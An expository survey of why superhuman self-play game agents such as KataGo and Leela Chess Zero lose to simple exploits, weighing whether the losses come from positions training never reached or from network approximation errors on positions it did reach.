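# Whether exploits of self-play agents come from unvisited game states or from approximation error

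## How self-play agents are trained and how they lose after release

Self-play trains a game-playing agent by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, here wins and losses. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that held first place on the public one-on-one ladder over a two-month deployment. Yet several well-known self-play agents have lost to simple tricks that people could learn and repeat. How to repair such agents depends on whether the losses come from game situations that training never reached or from errors in situations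 that it did reach.

The clearest case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and score the points they occupy or enclose. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, plays far better than any human. Yet Kellin Pelrine, an American player whom the Financial Times placed one level below the top amateur ranking, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server, with no computer help during play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023), which Pelrine co-authored, describes a separate program trained to beat KataGo. Pelrine learned his method from that program's game records.

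To beat the program, the human builds a small group of stones and lures the program into surrounding it, so that the program's own stones join into a large closed loop, called a cyclic group. The human then surrounds the loop and makes its capture certain before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game, KataGo examined 100,000 positions before each move. The inner group was in place by move 36, the loop was surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Pelrine also won after giving the KGS bot nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

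Without such a recipe, even the best humans need a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it in the second game of a three-game match with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours of thinking time against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, and that he had lost the first game heavily. The Korean journalist 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) that Shin won the match 2–1.

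### The training loop

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still uses as the framework for new work. KataGo is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a board position as input and has two parts. The policy network proposes moves by giving each one a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from that position.

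Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, start with random weights, so the first games are close to random play. The program chooses the moves for both sides, using a look-ahead search that the network guides. At the end of the game the rules supply a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The positions go into storage, each with that result and with π, the distribution over moves that the search produced there. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the following quantity on the stored positions:

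l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value network's estimate and p the policy network's list of move probabilities. The term (z − v)² penalises the gap between the predicted and actual results. The term with π and p trains the policy network to match the moves the search favoured, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. The networks then play the next games with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Search usually picks better moves than the policy network alone, so each round gives the policy network slightly better moves to imitate.

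*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo was trained. Each game yields only one result for the value network to learn from, so KataGo plays most turns quickly. It gives a quarter of them a full search of up to 1,000 positions and stores only those turns for training. Training draws on a moving window of the most recent positions, which grew from 250,000 to about 22 million. A candidate network replaces the current one only if it wins at least 100 of 200 test games against it. The main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games and about 241 million training positions, so the final window held less than a tenth of those positions.

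The program never plays an outside opponent in this loop, so its own choices determine its training distribution, meaning how often each kind of position occurs in the games it trains on. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes self-play methods as ones that teach themselves which examples to learn from. A position that neither copy steers toward will seldom appear, even if a different opponent could easily force it. Coverage is how well the training distribution includes the positions an opponent can force.

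Developers add randomness to widen the range of positions that agents visit in self-play. When KataGo runs a full search during training, a quarter of the initial preference among moves comes from random noise, so the search sometimes tries a move the policy network rates poorly. Backgammon, unlike Go, has randomness built in. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore note in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* that the dice bring up every state occasionally, whatever strategy the players follow.

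### Search and fixed weights

Before each move the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Starting from the current board, it walks down the tree and at each step takes the move c with the highest score

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) the policy network's probability for it, N(c) the number of times the search has already gone that way, and N the total for all the moves at that point. The formula favours moves that look good, and it also favours moves that the search has neglected. On reaching a position outside the tree, the program adds it, asks the network for a value, and averages that value into every position on the path back up. The number of positions a program examines in this way before a move is its number of search visits.

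KataGo plays better with more visits. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Their strongest KataGo network, playing from its policy alone, without search, rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. It reached about 3,063 with 8 visits and about 4,500 with 512, when the top human was rated 3,845. In chess, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, rated AlphaZero about 1,000 points lower without search. The KataGo ratings come from a chain of comparisons that assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Pelrine's wins violate that assumption, so the ratings describe only ordinary play.

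Search still depends on the network, because the value at the end of each branch is the value network's estimate unless that line of play reaches the end of the game. Search can correct a mistake whose consequences appear within the tree. If the refutation lies deeper, search passes the wrong estimate back up the tree, where it supports the same wrong move.

This search does not change the weights. Only the training loop does, and it needs millions of games, dedicated hardware and a test of each new network, so developers normally release finished weights that users run on their own machines. Because the released program does not change after a loss, human opponents can replay and refine a line that beat it. Wang and colleagues remark that people who play a bot repeatedly are in a sense running an adversarial attack on it.

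Fixed weights also make an agent easier for another agent to learn to beat. A player whose strategy no longer changes becomes part of the environment, so beating it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Researchers call an agent trained only to beat one fixed agent an adversary, and they call the fixed agent the victim. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with an AlphaZero-style loop in which it played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns.

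### Best response and exploitability

The best response to an agent is the strategy that does as well as possible against that one fixed opponent. Exploitability is how much the agent loses to its best response, compared with optimal play. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the shortfall of a strategy π as

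exploitability(π) = v* − min_b v(π, b)

where v(π, b) is the average payoff to π against an opponent strategy b, the minimum runs over every possible b, and v* is the payoff that optimal play guarantees. (Their full measure averages this shortfall over the two seats.)

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Optimal play chooses each option a third of the time and guarantees an average of 0, so v* = 0. Now suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this agent, an opponent who always plays rock averages 0, and one who always plays scissors averages −0.25. One who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, but the optimal player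 would only break even against it, so good results against strong opponents do not show that an agent is hard to exploit.

Computing the minimum exactly requires going through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers instead train an adversary and measure its winnings, which gives a lower bound on exploitability because no strategy can win more than the best response. Against the agent above, whose exploitability is 0.25, an adversary that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40% gains 0.15, and one that has learned only rock gains nothing.

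An adversary can miss much of an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues checked their method on games small enough for an exact answer. Against an agent that plays at random in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, their neural-network adversary found 4.07 units of a possible 4.74. Against a hold'em agent that always calls, it found 1.61 of 2.33, or 69%. In chess, their adversary beat an early version of an AlphaZero replica but found nothing against versions with at least twice as much training. They explain that the adversary never won, so it had no signal to learn from, which leaves open whether those versions had a weakness. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo tricked it into ending the game too early, and stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move. Their next adversary, which used the cyclic group, won 97% of its games even when KataGo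 searched 4,096 positions a move.

In games such as Go and chess, which have no hidden information and end only in a win, a loss or a draw, exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that an excellent chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They propose also measuring how much training an adversary needs. By that measure, KataGo took substantial computing power to beat, since the cyclic adversary used about 14% as much as had gone into training KataGo.

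In this field, an exploit is a repeatable way to beat an agent by using its specific mistakes rather than by playing better in general. A win through greater overall strength would reveal little about the agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested for this difference by checking whether wins formed a cycle. Their adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

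### Judging positions by likeness

A program that could store the right answer for every position would need no network. *Reinforcement Learning* rules this out for backgammon, which has roughly 10^20 states, and Go has far more. KataGo trained on 241 million positions, a tiny fraction of those possible, and after the opening almost every position in a new game is absent from its training data.

The network fills the gap by function approximation. It uses one set of weights to compute an output for any input, and training fits those weights to the available examples. Changing the weights to improve the output for one position also changes the outputs for others, especially those that produce similar internal signals. The network's design affects which positions produce similar signals. Networks of AlphaGo's type apply the same weights at every point of the board, so a pattern learned in one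 corner carries over to another. This suits Go, as Silver and colleagues explain, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board.

This training can produce superhuman play from positions that no one has seen before, but it doesn't guarantee good play from any particular position. Zahavy and colleagues caution that an agent with limited memory, computing power and experience settles on one near-optimal solution, which may generalise poorly to situations outside its training. An agent can also lose what it learned earlier in training. Timbers and colleagues found an end-of-game board on which their Go agent predicted certain victory but lost. Their best guess was that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of training, and that later training had overwritten what it learned from them.

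Exploits like Pelrine's have two competing explanations. The first is that they come from unvisited states. An opponent steers the game into a kind of position that is absent, or nearly absent, from the training distribution, and the network can evaluate it only by generalizing from other kinds of positions. The evaluation is badly wrong, and the agent acts on it.

The other explanation is approximation error, which means that training included positions like those the agent loses from, but the network still gives wrong outputs for them. The same weights are used for every position, so a network that is very accurate on average can still make large errors on particular positions.

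## The view that self-play never reached the losing positions

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself, so if it never makes a certain kind of move, it gets no practice answering that move. On this view, training games cover only a narrow range of positions, and the simple tricks that beat strong agents start outside that range.

### How training games narrow

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, measured the narrowing in AlphaZero by counting the distinct positions that came up at each stage of its training games. In these games, AlphaZero picks among its candidate moves at random for the first few turns, then plays the move its search visited most. In Connect Four, the curve of these counts bent sharply downward at the tenth move, where the random choice ended. Their variant, Go-Exploit, which starts many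 training games from stored mid-game positions, reached more distinct positions overall, especially late in the game.

After equal training in Go on a 9-by-9 board, the versions of Go-Exploit won 64% to 67% of their games against AlphaZero. They also predicted the results of their own games better, with an average squared error of 0.21 to 0.24 against AlphaZero's 0.29. All the test games started from the empty board, as AlphaZero's training games had. Wider coverage may not explain the whole gain, because Go-Exploit's games are shorter and each training step drew on about twice as many game results. KataGo varies its training games more mildly, by sampling the opening moves from its policy network and sometimes branching off with a different move. In Connect Four, this helped much less than Go-Exploit's method.

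The range of states that self-play visits can also shrink as the agent improves. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) describes an AlphaZero-style program on a game with only 4,257 states. Self-play reached at most about 1,500 of them, or 35%, and fewer once learning had settled. The paper presents this as a strength, since the program learned to skip irrelevant states. But the program learned which states to skip by playing itself, and another opponent might steer the game into them.

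Two results from 2026 complicate this view. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, training against the current copy of the agent produced a stronger player than training against saved older copies or one fixed rule-based player. The paper's hypothesis is that the fixed player kept driving games through the same few situations, so self-play may cover a wider range of positions than some alternatives. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, continued the training of a strong 9-by-9 Go network. Starting games from the positions it had misjudged most raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Neither ordinary self-play nor starting from randomly chosen stored positions brought any improvement, so variety alone was not enough to improve this already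 strong agent.

### What a record of games must contain

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out what data a learner needs to play safely against every opponent. Their learner has a fixed record of past games, cannot play more, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. When one side's gain is the other's loss, each strategy in that pair is optimal. The record covers a pair of strategies if every situation and move that the pair can produce has some chance of appearing in it.

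If an agent has no opponent, a record that covers the optimal strategy is enough to learn from. The agent can assume the worst about any option with little data behind it, and it loses nothing by ignoring unrecorded options because none of them beats the optimal strategy. This reasoning fails when there is an opponent, who may choose an unrecorded option.

Cui and Du prove the point with two small games. The row player chooses a1 or a2, the column player chooses b1 or b2, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

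| | Game 1, b1 | Game 1, b2 | Game 2, b1 | Game 2, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 (never seen) | 0.75 | 1 (never seen) | 0.75 |

The record holds unlimited data on three of the four combinations and none on a2 against b1. In Game 1 the equilibrium is a1 against b1, where switching alone would cut the row player's payoff from 0.25 to 0 or raise the column player's loss from 0.25 to 0.5. In Game 2 the equilibrium is a2 against b2, where switching alone would cut the row player's payoff from 0.75 to 0.5 or raise the column player's loss from 0.75 to 1. The record covers the equilibrium in both games, which would be enough for a single agent. But both games produce identical records, so the learner cannot tell from the data which one it is playing.

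A row player who settles on a2 plays perfectly in Game 2, but in Game 1 an opponent who answers with b1 leaves that player with nothing. A row player who settles on a1 is safe in Game 1, but in Game 2 the opponent can hold that player to 0.25 when optimal play guarantees 0.75. Mixing the options does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses a1, and q the probability that the column player chooses b1. Add up how far each player's guaranteed result falls short of optimal play:

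Game 1: shortfall ≥ 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25(1 − q)

Game 2: shortfall ≥ 0.25p + 0.25q

The two right-hand sides sum to 0.5 whatever p and q are, so the shortfall is at least 0.25 in at least one game. More data on the three visible combinations cannot lower this minimum.

In general, the record must cover every strategy that either player could use against the other's equilibrium strategy. Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker one works for all games, including games such as Go in which the players take turns. When it holds, their learner's shortfall is at most on the order of

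√(C* · S · A · B · H³ / n)

where n is the number of recorded games, S the number of states, A and B the numbers of moves open to each player, and H the length of a game. C* compares how often a one-sided deviation produces a situation with how often the record includes it, and takes the largest such ratio. If some deviation leads to a situation that the record never includes, C* is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

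Many games need less data than this worst case. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, showed that a learner needs good data on the equilibrium and on whichever deviation could still be best on the most favourable reading of the data, but only enough data on the other deviations to rule them out. In their example, each player has three options, the equilibrium payoff is 0.5, and any one-sided deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25. Suppose half the samples show the equilibrium and 0.1% show each deviation. To find the equilibrium to within 0.01, the earlier bound requires on the order of 1/(0.001 × 0.01²), or ten million, samples. The newer bound requires about 1/(0.5 × 0.01²), or 20,000, because roughly a thousand samples are enough to show that the deviations are mistakes. Rare visits can therefore be enough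 when an opponent's option is plainly bad, but an option with no visits at all remains a possible best reply.

### From fixed records to self-play

The theorem does not prove that self-play must fail, because a self-play agent gathers its own data. In the two small games, it would need to try a2 against b1 only once to learn which game it was in. Go also has known rules, so a program can play out any position and can always obtain the information it lacks, though doing so takes a lot of computation. Cui and Du's learner also treats every state separately, whereas a neural network generalises and may guess an unseen case correctly.

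The theorem is relevant to the data from a finished training run, because those games are fixed and the released weights depend on them. If both copies of the agent wrongly stop playing a move early in training because it looks bad, they have few ways to discover the mistake through self-play other than random noise and search.

Developers cannot easily check for such gaps either. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) criticises the coverage condition as circular. The condition refers to the equilibrium, so one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data suffice to find it, and nobody knows it for Go on a full-sized board.

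### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for exploits in simulated contact sports between two robots. The victims, taken from an earlier project, had each trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training time.

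In one game a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, though against the two other victims this adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

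Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by physically interfering with the runner or through what the runner saw. They replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so it was physically able to win and had fallen because of how it responded to seeing the adversary. Blinding hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

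Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 internal signals from the victims' policy networks at each time step of games against an ordinary opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these signals and used it to calculate how likely the signals from other games were. Games against the adversary produced the least likely signals. Other ordinary opponents mostly produced signals about as likely as those from held-out games against the original opponent, although in humanoid sumo their signals were as unusual as those from games against a player moving at random. The result fits the coverage view, since the adversary caused internal signals that normal play seldom produced.

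Retraining gives the view mixed support. After the runner trained against the adversary, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%, which suggests that the runner had lacked practice. But repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained runner at least as often, this time by lying on the ground and tripping it.

### Searching for bad starting situations in football

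In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) presented MADRID, a method that searches, without training an adversary, for starting situations in which a trained agent plays badly. They applied it to TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a hand-made sequence of tasks and self-play, and had beaten earlier agents by a wide margin.

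A starting situation consists of the coordinates of the ball and 20 outfield players. MADRID shifts these slightly at random, runs the game for 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000), and estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much better another team would have done in its place:

regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

Here T is TiZero and R is a reference team, either one of 48 versions of TiZero saved during training or one of three simple built-in bots. V(X, Y) is 1 if team X scores against team Y, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if nobody scores. For each reference team and each of 160 areas of the pitch, MADRID keeps the situation with the highest regret and uses it as a starting point for further changes. In about 90% of the situations it found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero.

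One of TiZero's weaknesses looks like a direct result of playing against copies with the same habits. Its players always sprint, so its defenders never practice against an attacker who moves slowly with the ball. In one situation, such an attacker walked past three defenders and scored. Other errors fit the view less well. For example, TiZero often passes to teammates who are clearly offside, even though the offside rule applies throughout its training matches. MADRID also places the players directly into these situations, so it does not show that an opponent could force them in a match.

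Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), which includes the football work, also tests a training method called MAESTRO. The method chooses the opponent and the setting together, looking for the pair in which the agent has the highest regret. In a small example from the thesis, choosing them separately, each by its highest average regret, gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, while the worst pair has 0.6. In a grid-based shooting game and a car-racing game, agents trained with MAESTRO beat specialists that had trained only on the test map, which the MAESTRO agents had never seen. This fits the coverage view, since broad experience helped more than practice on the map itself.

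### If almost every position is new

The most serious objection to this view is that KataGo meets new positions in every game and usually wins anyway, so novelty alone cannot explain its losses.

The experiments with robots and football strengthen the objection. Gleave and colleagues also tested the victims against two unfamiliar, untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that did not move. These won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shoot-out, but less than 1% in sumo and in the runner's game. The victims' network signals were only slightly less unusual against the random opponent than against the adversary, so unusual signals alone do not lead to defeat. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims cope with unfamiliar observations unless an adversary has optimised them. Likewise, when Samvelyan and colleagues placed the players and ball at random, TiZero did slightly better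 than the reference teams.

Defenders of the view can reply that coverage concerns kinds of positions and not individual ones. Zhang, Bai and Jiang supply a precise version of this idea. Instead of counting unseen situations, they compare the errors that a value function could make in two places:

C = max over f of [error of f on the opponent's positions ÷ error of f on the training positions]

Here f ranges over the functions available to the learner, such as those a given network can represent. The error is the average squared difference between f's value for a position and the value implied by what happens next. If C is small, any function that is accurate on the training positions is also accurate on the positions the opponent reaches, even if they are new. If C is large, some function can fit the training positions well and still be badly wrong on the opponent's, and the training data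 can't rule it out. Most new Go positions would belong to the first case and the positions in an exploit to the second. Training an adversary is a way of searching for positions of the second kind, which a random opponent rarely reaches.

This reply makes the view harder to test. Calculating C for a network of KataGo's size would be extremely difficult, and without an independent measure, a defender could call any losing position a new kind after the fact. The view still makes a prediction. If the network errs only because its training data left the error uncorrected, adding enough games of the losing kind should remove the error without any change to the network's design. Developers can add these games by starting training games from chosen positions, as Zahavy and colleagues did with chess puzzles.

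## The view that the network misjudges positions it has trained on

On the approximation-error view, an agent can be exploitable even if self-play missed nothing important. Approximation errors are likely because training lowers the average error over all stored positions, and a rare mistake hardly changes that average. Suppose that in one position out of every 10,000, the value network predicts a certain win when the game is lost. Its squared error there is (−1 − 1)² = 4, which adds 0.0004 to the average. Trudeau and Bowling's 9-by-9 Go agents had average squared errors of 0.21 to 0.29, so removing the mistake would reduce an average that size by less than 0.2%. But an opponent who can force that position wins every time. Search also hides many of the network's errors, so strong results don't show that the network is accurate on its own.

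### Three kinds of error

A capacity limit is an error that no setting of the network's weights could remove, so more training data cannot remove it either. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) cites theoretical work suggesting that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A larger or differently built network might overcome a capacity limit, which is one reason to try a vision transformer in Go.

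A learned shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in almost every training position but for the wrong reason. One theory of KataGo's cyclic-group losses is that the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, with a shortcut that fails when the group forms a loop. Training on more games of the usual kind only reinforces a shortcut, but training on enough games in which it fails can remove it if the results of those games are correct.

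The third kind is inconsistency, where a network gives different answers to equivalent positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It compares the program's evaluations before and after mirroring 400,000 positions from a game database. It also rotates and reflects 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where the board's orientation doesn't matter. AlphaZero's training formula has no term comparing the answers to two such boards. Developers can remove much of this error by adding the rotated and mirrored copies to the training data, or by building the symmetry into the network.

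### Adding two stones to a Go board

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors very close to ordinary Go positions. They added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from 99 recorded games by programs and professionals, then checked whether a strong program made a gross mistake.

They call a stone meaningless if adding it changes the winning chances no more than passing would. To measure this they used an examiner, a strong KataGo network searching 800 positions a move. If V(s) is the examiner's estimate for position s, and F(s, a) is the same position with stone a added and the same player to move, the condition is

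|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1

The stone also had to lie inside territory that one side already held. When they added two stones, one was black and one was white, and each had to meet the condition.

An attack on the value network succeeded if the network's estimate was within 0.15 of the examiner's before the change and at least 0.5 away from it afterwards. An attack on the policy network succeeded if the network switched from a good move to one that lowered the winning probability by at least 0.5, even though the original move was still good.

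Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. Lan and colleagues searched backwards from the end of the game. A point where a stone matters late in the game usually matters earlier too, so they could rule that point out for all earlier positions. They also checked the target network's answer first and ran the slow examiner only on promising cases, which removed more than 99% of candidates. The search was usually over 100 times faster than checking every altered position.

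With up to two added stones, the attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of games against the bare networks of four programs, including KataGo. Search made KataGo more robust, as tests on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself showed:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Value attack succeeded | Policy attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
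| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures count games in which the search found at least one failure, so they do not mean that KataGo goes wrong in 58% of altered positions. But the mistakes were simple. In one, KataGo saved four of its own stones when it could have captured a much more valuable white group. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every bad move by a network without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those by networks with search.

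Lan and colleagues traced many of the policy errors to the network relying too heavily on the last move, which it receives as part of its input along with other recent moves. The last move is a good clue in games between strong players, who seldom waste one. To test this explanation, they averaged the policy's output with its output for the same board when an earlier move was presented as the last. Without any retraining, this cut the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on KataGo's network from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%.

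It is doubtful that the altered positions are still familiar to the network. They differ from the originals at only two of 361 points, and a human sees the same position. But strong players almost never put a stone in settled territory while a large group is in danger. The one-stone version also inserts a pass into the move record, which is very rare in the middle of a game. A defender of the coverage view can therefore say that the network had never seen such a sequence. Lan and colleagues show that accuracy on a position need not carry over to a near-copy of it. This is evidence of approximation error only if the near-copy counts as the same kind of position. They were also unable to steer real games into these positions.

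### Policy and value networks that contradict each other

Small solved games avoid some of this uncertainty, because researchers can check the network's output against the right answer in every position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4-by-4 version of it, and Connect Four. In tic-tac-toe it soon played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value network was badly wrong in many legal positions, sometimes confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. In some of these positions the policy network still picked the winning move.

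No term in AlphaZero's training formula requires the policy and value networks to agree. To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value network into a second policy that looks one move ahead and gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the estimated value of the resulting position. They then measured how much the two policies differ by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ordinary policy to the second one.

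They changed training in two ways. The agent randomly switched to the value-based policy for some of its moves, so both networks affected play. For each stored position, they also added the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped version that changed the value network's output most. To find hard test positions in the larger games, they made a trained AlphaZero play its least-favoured move at every turn and collected the endgame positions it badly misjudged. On these positions, the changes reduced the average squared value error from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Disagreement fell by 76% and 56.5% respectively.

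Grupen and colleagues trace both the value errors and the disagreement between the policy and value networks partly to exploration. In tic-tac-toe, the value errors were largest in positions that training had seldom or never visited, and large errors almost disappeared when training games started from random positions. The disagreement persisted and was higher than in ordinary AlphaZero. It looks like an error that more data leaves in place, but the measure exaggerates it. Suppose one move wins and four lose, and both networks are perfect. The value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of e/(e + 4/e), or about 65%, while the ordinary policy gives it 100%. The divergence is then 0.43, although the networks agree completely. Because some of the measured disagreement reflects a confident policy, the value errors are better evidence, and they support the coverage view.

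### Rules that networks learn badly

Some games have simple winning rules that networks struggle to learn. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses against perfect play if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of 1s. Otherwise, that player can win. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary, with column counts of 1, 2, 2 and 5. Two counts are odd, so the player to move can win by taking the whole heap of nine, which leaves counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4.

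The rule depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single digit can reverse the answer, and someone who sees all the heaps but one may know nothing about who is winning. In Go, someone who sees most of the board usually has a good idea of the result.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network identified the winning side in about 90% of positions with five heaps, slightly over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. In the seven-heap game, even a search of more than four million positions didn't find any of the three winning first moves. The agent's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training, so that rating didn't reveal the problem.

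They then ran two controls on the five-heap game, which has only 3,840 positions. First, they replaced the network with a table that stores a separate answer for each position. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network, but its value estimates were no more accurate. Second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps, which removes parity from the winning strategy. The original type of network learned this version within ten rounds.

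The controls suggest that the network causes the bad moves, but they don't show that it lacks the capacity to represent good ones. Networks with hand-set weights can compute parity perfectly, so suitable weights can exist without training finding them. Changing the input may help more than adding games. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page on Riis's later work, compares a network that sees only the current position with one that also sees the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn how to answer the opponent's last move.

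Zhou and Riis used one small type of network and 50 to 100 search simulations per move, and they do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. They found a similar error in Leela Chess Zero. In a chess position they built to work like a small game of Nim, Leela's policy network gave a 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move. The value network evaluated the winning move correctly, and search found that move after searching three positions.

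In a Go ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes. Human players learn this early, but the 2019 analysis of ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero, found that its network learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. Wu gave KataGo's network information about ladders as an extra input, so it does not have to work them out from the stones alone.

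### Checking strong programs against exact answers

Chess endgame tablebases list the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero in all nontrivial three- and four-piece endings. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In endings with a king and pawn on each side, an early network made mistakes in 10% of 4.7 million positions. A network with much more training made mistakes in 0.44% of them. When that network searched 400 positions per move, it made mistakes in only 423.

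The remaining errors were concentrated in rarer kinds of position. When a queen faces a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws. Without search, the strong network erred in 2% of these draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, found that accuracy depended more on how many positions lay at a given distance from the end of the game than on the distance itself. This favours the coverage view, although the counts come from the tablebases and not from Leela's training games.

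Other mistakes look too simple to be explained well by rarity. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested winning positions in which a king, queen and rook face a king and one pawn. Leela's network without search gave away the win in 1.1% of these positions, and in about half of those mistakes its pieces were attacking the pawn. Human players usually take such a pawn, which leaves the opponent helpless. Still, strong copies of the same program may seldom play on in such one-sided positions during self-play.

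Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, ran a similar check in Go, using 22 composed endgame puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. With more visits, the success rate rose further and then fell. In a modified version of one puzzle, KataGo switched to a winning move after about 1,600 visits but changed to a losing one as the search continued. Its value estimates for winning and losing moves were too similar for search to tell the moves apart.

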